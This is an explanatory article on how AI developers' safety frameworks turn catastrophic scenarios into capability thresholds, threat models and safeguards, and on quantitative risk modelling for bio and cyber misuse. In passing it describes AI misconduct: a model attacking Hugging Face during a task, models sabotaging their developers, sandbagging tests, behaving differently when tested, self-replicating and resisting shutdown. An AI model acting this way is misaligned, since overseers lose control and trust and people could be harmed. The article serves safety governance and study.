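# How AI developers turn catastrophic scenarios into capability thresholds and safeguards

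## What the frameworks are and where they came from

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for its own most capable models. The rules describe the protections the developer should have in place if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe or could cause one by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies wrote their rules for disasters that have not happened, so much of the work is turning imagined events into something that engineers can test for and guard against.

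In a thought experiment about a biological attack, a handful of people want to start a deadly epidemic. The best qualified of them has a bachelor's degree in biology. They have textbooks, a search engine and some money, but they get stuck at the steps where a trained specialist would know what had gone wrong. If they also had a language model that answered as the specialist would, at any hour and without requiring a reason, would they get further, and if so, far enough to kill a great many people?

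Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the same scenario in one row of a table. The left column gives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer calls for stronger protections. This one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The middle column gives Anthropic's own plan, which is to keep up its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, first switched on in May 2025. These include classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find holes in the defences, and security for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without its owner's safeguards. In the right column, Anthropic recommends that any developer be able to make a strong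 argument that neither its product nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The table row keeps the story's kind of person, kind of help and size of harm, but leaves out the pathogen, the probability and the plot. It also adds safeguards, which are any technical, physical or organisational protections that lower the chance or size of the harm. This simplification is useful because a laboratory can test whether a model helps people with basic training, while nobody can test whether there will be an epidemic. But the test result only matters if the reasoning that connects it to the epidemic is sound. That reasoning is the threat model, a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where an AI system makes the difference.

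### Misuse, loss of control and the missing statistics

The biological attack is a case of misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. In loss of control, a model does harm by acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. Anthropic (2023) built its first policy around these two risks and called the second "autonomy and replication". The current policy also has a row for loss of control, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of some subterfuge. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

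The two kinds of harm need different protections. A developer guards against misuse by putting barriers between a person and the model. To guard against loss of control, it has to contain the model itself, and some of the evidence becomes doubtful because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic's plan for sabotage by its own models is therefore quite unlike its plan for weapons. Instead of listing barriers, Anthropic promises regular public reports on what its models can do, what they tend to do (their propensities), how it monitors them and how much risk it sees.

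Anthropic's 2023 policy also separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing it. Someone could steal a model before its release, or the model could escape while the company was using it in-house. This is why the frameworks cover the period before release, and why internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, is a separate subject.

Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control using past frequency, as a motor insurer does with accidents. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. No such event is known, but the record is too short to rule out even a high rate. When something has happened zero times in *n* years, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on its yearly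 rate at about 3/*n*. For the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year.

Even this calculation assumes that the danger stays constant from year to year, but it does not. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told governments that the general pace of AI progress is predictable but the arrival of specific skills, including dangerous ones, is not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of having a rocket boost. A buyer there could learn little about a new car's safety from the accident record of last year's model.

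Loss of control now has a small historical record. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The incident shows that the early steps of such a scenario can occur, but it doesn't show how often catastrophe would follow. OpenAI also tightened its controls afterwards, so its next models run under different conditions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability. If he is right, even a long record of incidents would mostly reflect the precautions in place at the time.

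### The if-then idea and the laboratory

The developers had no figure for how often such catastrophes happen, so they settled on a conditional rule: if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place. Amodei said in his 2023 speech that if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

Much of the rule's appeal is that people can support it without agreeing on when X will arrive. Someone who thinks models will never be much use to a bioterrorist and someone who expects them to be by next spring can both accept it, because the most expensive protections are required only once the capability appears. But the rule works only if developers notice X in time. Amodei therefore gave regular testing during the scaling-up of models as much emphasis as the rule itself, so that the company would not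 create a dangerous ability without knowing it.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the US government's four biosafety levels for laboratories. At biosafety level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing air-supplied suits. The organism determines the level, and the laboratory must have the right room before the organism comes in. Under Anthropic's system, a chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable for that to matter. A model would need ASL-3 measures if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomous ability. Each level had separate measures for storing a model's weights and for letting people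 use the model.

Anthropic itself pointed out the comparison's main weakness, which is that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the higher AI levels dealt with systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. A microbiologist also usually knows what is in a vial before opening it, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do only after making at least part of it. To have safeguards ready in time, the developer has to forecast the model's capabilities.

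Anthropic has since retreated from much of the scheme. In 2024 it stopped using the levels to classify models and kept them as names for groups of safeguards. In 2025 it dropped its promise to define each next level in advance, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not emerge together in neat groups. In its 2026 policy, it dropped fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid and called instead for a convincing argument that the risk is low. This approach is more flexible, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list.

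*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, still uses the analogy. It would have federal agencies set AI hazard levels modeled on biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories, with required safeguards for each. This would address what is probably the largest difference between biosafety levels and AI developers' frameworks. Public agencies write the biosafety levels, whereas an AI developer writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and then decides what the results mean.

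That arrangement gives a company a reason not to find X, because it would then have to pay for Y. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in 2026. The costly consequences had given it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

### From one policy to a dozen

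The idea for the frameworks came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became the independent testing organisation METR. Anthropic worked with that team on its first policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit as a prototype for regulation and said he hoped for a "race to the top" among companies. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024.

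Four days after that, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The commitments had no legal force, but they turned the practice of three companies into something governments could expect of the rest. By March 2026, Williams and Freund had counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, and they describe the documents as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

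| Developer | First edition | Current edition | Names for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; others by subject |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 15, 2025 | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Critical Capability Levels |

The developers revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. In its most extensive rewrite, in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's scale to two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical could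 open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model may pose severe risk without mitigation. Rijo explains in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026) that version 3.1 of the company's framework added a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm, in addition to the alert thresholds that warn of an approaching Critical Capability Level.

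OpenAI's edition is the oldest of the three and may soon be replaced. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds it had first outlined in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### The path from scenario to action

The companies divide up the process differently (Google DeepMind counts five stages), but they all take a scenario through much the same steps. OpenAI's model Astra went through them publicly in the summer of 2026. The scenario was an AI system that breaks into well-defended computer networks. OpenAI had made this its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which its *Path to Astra* describes as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

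Developers then measure what the model can do. For misuse, they usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The results depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, which is easy to do badly. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

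At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI thought on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level and concluded on September 1, after more tests, that it was. Outsiders can interpret the same kind of evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

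Developers increasingly set out such judgements as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this form. It has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient, followed by limitations and an overall assessment. Such an assessment may reach a different conclusion depending on whether it concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, or marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given what other companies' models already make possible.

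The safeguards depend on the model's stage of development or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. Those protections also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was built to refuse.

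A model sometimes gains a capability before the protections for it are in place. For example, OpenAI paused internal work on the model Astra in August, and later that month a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to computing systems that met the new security standard.

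## Choosing scenarios and breaking them into steps

A developer can imagine far more disasters than it can test for, so it has to choose. OpenAI has published explicit rules for doing this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which it puts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk from it meets five criteria:

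- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: there are tests, or OpenAI can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm of that size.
- Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
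- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three areas pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself).

The 2021 baseline helps OpenAI notice gradual increases. If OpenAI instead compared each model with what was available a month earlier, including its own previous model, many small increases could add up to a large one without any single model looking dangerous.

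OpenAI sets a high bar for severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under those laws but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it chose this bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

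### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI's 2023 framework also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. In 2025 the company moved the nuclear and radiological category into a lower tier called research categories, where it develops threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical threshold. It reasoned that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, the materials and equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

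OpenAI put most of what it had called model autonomy into the same tier. The tier includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a many-step task such as a cyberattack without human direction, and autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources on its own. It also has categories for sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on tests) and for undermining safeguards.

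OpenAI places persuasion in neither tier. It argues that the harms of persuasion do not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies require action by society as a whole. The company handles persuasion by prohibiting political manipulation in its usage rules and by investigating influence operations.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's changes split AI safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now prepares only for dangers that somebody has named and can measure. He considers this approach doomed, especially against autonomous replication. OpenAI also dropped "unknown unknowns" as a risk category, so the framework covers a new danger only after the company has recognised it and revised the document.

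Mowshowitz's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 edition described a Critical model as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He accepts part of the reasoning behind the "irremediable" criterion: if people can repair a harm after it starts, a developer has less need to prepare for it. But a very persuasive model could talk people out of repairing the harm, or convince them that it was not persuasive at all.

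The best reply to Mowshowitz is that OpenAI attaches a response to each research category. If a model at High or Critical in a tracked area also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against the model itself. If a model sandbags, testers would either find a way around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. A capability can therefore change what OpenAI does before anyone has a good test for it. However, OpenAI calls these responses "potential" and doesn't promise to carry them out.

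The Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 gives some support to both sides. The model's behaviour came close to what OpenAI had described as long-range autonomy. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model combining this ability with strong hacking skills might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, but the warning did not prevent the attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the company's decision to rewrite the framework both to the attack and to Astra's approach to the Critical level. The 2025 criteria still applied when OpenAI judged Astra in September. Mowshowitz has the better argument on persuasion, because OpenAI gives it no category and no response.

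### Different companies, different lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind consider harms of similar size but have chosen different dangers. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe used the same figures as OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It also required that the event be impossible without the model, which resembles OpenAI's "net new" condition.

Cybersecurity is one of the clearest differences between developers. Anthropic's policy once described a dangerous level of hacking ability but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, although it continued to test for the ability. Anterola and colleagues report that in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's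 Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, but this had no consequence under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own, drawing on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It also expanded its coverage of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds in general as ad hoc and thinly justified, which seems fair given that two companies with similar expertise reached opposite conclusions about persuasion.

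### From a story to a chain of steps

After choosing a scenario, a developer needs to break it into parts small enough to examine. Safety engineers have two standard methods for doing this. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to every combination of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a broken valve, and works forwards through the sequences of events that could follow.

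*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, adapts these methods to AI. It describes each scenario by its actor, target and vector, which is the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm. The same method can cover a model that sabotages its developer, with the model as the actor.

An attacker's resources determine which steps are hard. A step that defeats an amateur can be routine for a state laboratory with more training, money, equipment and time. Developers therefore need to specify the attacker in a threat model before they can identify where an AI model would help.

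OpenAI divides the development of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anterola and colleagues use a similar list and sort the stages by the obstacles an attacker faces. At first the obstacle is mostly a lack of information. Later it is physical access, screening by suppliers, or tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from texts. A language model directly lowers the information barrier, but its effect on the others is smaller and harder to measure.

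The most important step in the chain is the bottleneck, where most attempts now fail. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests that in a cyberattack this might be navigating a large codebase, if attackers rarely succeed at it without a language model.

Researchers identify bottlenecks in different ways. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The study then estimated how much AI reduced the resources needed for that step. SaferAI instead looks at the chance of success. The two measures can give different results because a step that takes few resources may still usually fail.

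### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that groups make ten attempts a year at some attack, and that each attempt has to get through five steps, with success chances of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The chance of getting through all five is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0045.

Ten attempts a year then produce 0.045 successes on average, or about one every 22 years. The table gives the effect of several changes.

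| Change | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Step 1 rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 1.11 times |
| Step 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0180 | 0.180 | 4 times |
| Steps 2 to 5 rise to 0.3, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.6 | 0.0146 | 0.146 | 3.24 times |
| Attempts rise from 10 to 20 | 0.0045 | 0.090 | 2 times |

A model that makes the first step certain raises the risk by only 11%, while help with the fourth step quadruples it. A developer that tests only the first step could therefore record a perfect score and learn almost nothing about the danger. Even a modest score on the fourth step should worry it a great deal.

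The last two rows show that looking only for one dramatic improvement can miss the danger. Moderate help at four steps raises the risk nearly as much as a breakthrough at the bottleneck. A model could also double the risk without making any step easier, by persuading twice as many groups that the attack is worth trying.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the five numbers is correct only if each one is the chance of passing that step *among attempts that passed all the earlier ones*. In symbols, where *s*₁ to *s*₅ stand for success at each step,

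P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₅ | *s*₁, …, *s*₄).

If an analyst instead uses the average for all attackers at each step, the calculated risk can be badly wrong. Suppose half the groups in the example are skilled. They pass step 4 one time in five and always pass step 5, while the other half always fail at both. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.5, but every group that passes step 4 also passes step 5. The chance of passing both steps is therefore 0.1, twice the 0.05 found by multiplying the averages, so the true risk is twice the calculated one. The calculation can also overstate the risk, for instance if success at one step alerts the police and makes the next step harder.

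For biology, Anterola and colleagues account for the link between steps by making separate estimates for each type of actor, since much of that link comes from shared skill. They acknowledge that their cyber model leaves the link out. SaferAI asks experts how likely each step is to succeed given only that the previous step succeeded. This shortcut is exact if nobody can reach a step without clearing all the earlier ones, which is a reasonable assumption for some attacks but not all.

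Ignoring alternative routes causes another error. If an attacker can get past the fourth step in two independent ways, each with a 0.1 chance, and can try both, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A model would then nearly double the risk just by pointing out the second route. Anterola and colleagues think that two of the biological stages have substitutable routes, so a simple chain understates the danger. They leave open whether there are enough such routes to matter.

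### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

SaferAI has estimated the values in chains like this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get the expected annual loss in dollars.

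They favoured attacks with a long history, which gave them data to start from but also tilts the models towards ordinary crime and away from the unprecedented events in the safety frameworks. They also kept only attacks where they expected AI to help noticeably, so it is not very surprising that they usually found that it did.

They first estimated each quantity for a world without AI, using police, government and industry data, and a specialist reviewed each model. These data are limited because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often hide attacks. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

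Nobody can look up what a given test score means for crime, so Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again.

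One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 of these sets of answers from each expert, and it was the only one the human panel covered. For the rest, the authors had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

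With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing by hobbyists. No single quantity explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Losses fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder these attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

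These estimates are very uncertain. When human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Once the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human experts' figures. The human experts' average was also above the range that held the middle half of their outcomes, so a few extreme possibilities accounted for much of it. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

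The forecasts have also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues modelled a future system that could solve every task in two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. By July 2026, about half a year later, the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, though they were still far from that rate on BountyBench.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability would cause $67.9 billion in extra annual harm if anyone could use it. They started from an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result scales with this figure, so its uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives to defenders.

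They rely only on the conclusion that open access would add more than a billion dollars of harm a year, which holds across the whole range. But about 73% of the total comes from many small crimes, namely phishing, email fraud and common malware. Adding these up does not give the probability of a single enormous attack, which is what the frameworks are about.

### Why biology has no comparable model

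For biological attacks there is much less to start from. Murray and colleagues report that Halstead and Righetti have estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could complete a difficult laboratory task. Such an estimate links a possible test result to a risk, but it still depends on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack and what would happen at the other steps.

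Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their cyber method to biology and concluded that they could not produce a usable number. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody has measured how often they are attempted, how likely an attacker is to complete every step, or how much harm they typically cause. Specialists can estimate the chance that an imagined attacker would complete a given step, but they have no past attacks to check these estimates against.

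They found no published exercise that covers the whole chain, estimates each stage separately, compares the results with a clear baseline and is trusted by several companies. Controlled trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest on some of these points. Existing tests concentrate on the early stages, where the barrier is a lack of information and models already score near the top. In the invented example, this is like testing the step that rises from 0.9 to 1.

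Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a rule that developers cannot apply yet. Developers would strengthen protections when a simulation based on expert estimates showed the attacker's chance of success rising by more than a preset amount, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. Most of the increase would have to come from the stages that now stop attackers, because better answers to questions models already answer well would change little. They also warn that biological design software and laboratory automation are weakening physical and hands-on barriers, so a bottleneck experts identify this year may not last long.

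## Writing a capability threshold

After breaking a scenario into steps, a developer has to describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protections. For misuse, the developer has to specify whose ability to cause harm the model increases, what kind of harm, from what baseline, and by how much.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a fairly complete example. A model reaches it if it gives "novices" "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

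Changing any of these choices can move a model across the threshold. Suppose testers set a difficult laboratory task (the figures here are invented). With the tools of 2021, 5% of novices and 60% of trained biologists finish it. The developer's previous model raises the novices' rate to 20%. Its new model raises the novices' rate to 25% and the biologists' rate to 70%. On a harder task, which matters only for a much larger attack, the new model raises the novices' rate from 1% to 1.5%.

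| Rule for crossing the threshold | Result for the new model | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles novices' success compared with 2021 tools | 5% to 25%, or 5 times | Yes |
| The same, but for trained biologists | 60% to 70%, or 1.17 times | No |
| The same, but compared with the previous model | 20% to 25%, or 1.25 times | No |
| The same, but success must rise tenfold | 5 times | No |
| The same, but on the task for a larger attack | 1% to 1.5%, or 1.5 times | No |

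The model may still be dangerous despite a "No" in this table, because ten more biologists in every hundred finish the task, and they are more likely than novices to manage the rest of an attack. The result for novices also depends on the rule chosen, since the new model meets a threshold of doubling their success rate but would not meet one that required half of them to succeed. OpenAI's word "meaningful" is compatible with either rule.

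### The thresholds side by side

The next table compares the current misuse thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest edition of Google DeepMind's rules. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

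| Threshold | Whose ability | Baseline | How much | Towards what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of a few leading specialists | Novel weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
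| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create the threat | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory tools | Not stated | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or completes the whole process without people | A highly dangerous novel threat; for the model alone, a regulated or novel biological one |
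| Google DeepMind CBRN CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks | Removes them, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | More and larger cyberattacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | The model itself, with tools | Not stated | Finds and builds zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Catastrophe from a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
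| Google DeepMind cyber CCL | Not stated | No generative AI | Sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind harmful-manipulation CCL | Not stated | No generative AI | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic still has no cyber threshold. For biology, the three companies seem to be worried about much the same people, but OpenAI and Anthropic describe them by their training, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. A professional virologist with a small budget fits Google DeepMind's description but is not a novice. A biology graduate with a very rich backer counts as a novice for OpenAI but might fall outside Google DeepMind's range.

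The baselines differ as well. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so a model has to add slightly more to reach Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Google DeepMind gives no date, so its baseline will shift as other tools improve. Google DeepMind also doesn't specify whether specialised biological design software counts as generative AI.

OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with creating the weapon, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 also requires help with deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through creating the weapon but could not help them deploy it would therefore reach High but might not reach CB-1.

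Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is harder to interpret because "severe" could describe either the possible harm or the expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000, or ten deaths a year. The model crosses the threshold if "severe" describes the attack, but probably not if it describes the ten expected deaths.

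OpenAI's wording on biology does not determine the size of the harm either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on compliance with Californian and European law, sets its bar for severe harm close to that of California's SB 53 and far below the Preparedness Framework's. Yet its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word. The document also partly fills a gap in the High threshold for cyber, which does not specify an attacker. The matching tier concerns uplift to "small organizations".

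OpenAI's Critical threshold depends mainly on what the model can do by itself, so whose ability it raises is largely irrelevant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the lower High threshold in cybersecurity also depends on "automating", although a model might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI gives automation as an example of removing bottlenecks, so a large boost to human hackers could still qualify as High.

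Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it by changing people's beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with them. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that persuades many people but not a model that only drafts posts for someone else to distribute. Google does not list the settings, and it calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

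OpenAI includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind also expects society to be able to defend itself against manipulation. It treats this as a reason to avoid very costly security for models capable of it, but keeps its manipulation threshold.

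### Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic defines CB-2 in more detail than CB-1. CB-2 covers models that can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's test case, a well-resourced team uses the model to get from designing an agent to spreading it. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

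The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. Anthropic chose this description to match groups that might realistically attempt such an attack. These groups don't need a model to explain ordinary laboratory work, so a perfect score on questions that a new PhD can answer would be weak evidence that a model had reached CB-2.

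Anthropic suggests that the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the difficulty of reaching the threshold depends heavily on this figure. If it had written "tens of thousands", a model could reach the threshold by matching a much more common level of skill, while "a dozen" would have made the threshold far harder to reach.

The work has to include designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and, where relevant, disseminating it. The model doesn't have to do all of this alone, because the threshold depends on what the team can accomplish with its help. A model that supplied only the missing design skill could meet the threshold if the team could handle the rest, but not if dissemination also required a leading specialist and the model couldn't help with that.

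The baseline is a world in which the best AI models available are those from 2023. Its fixed date, like that of OpenAI's 2021 baseline, keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed.

Anthropic also assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier were materials or hands-on skill, the team might still fail even if a model replaced the specialist's advice.

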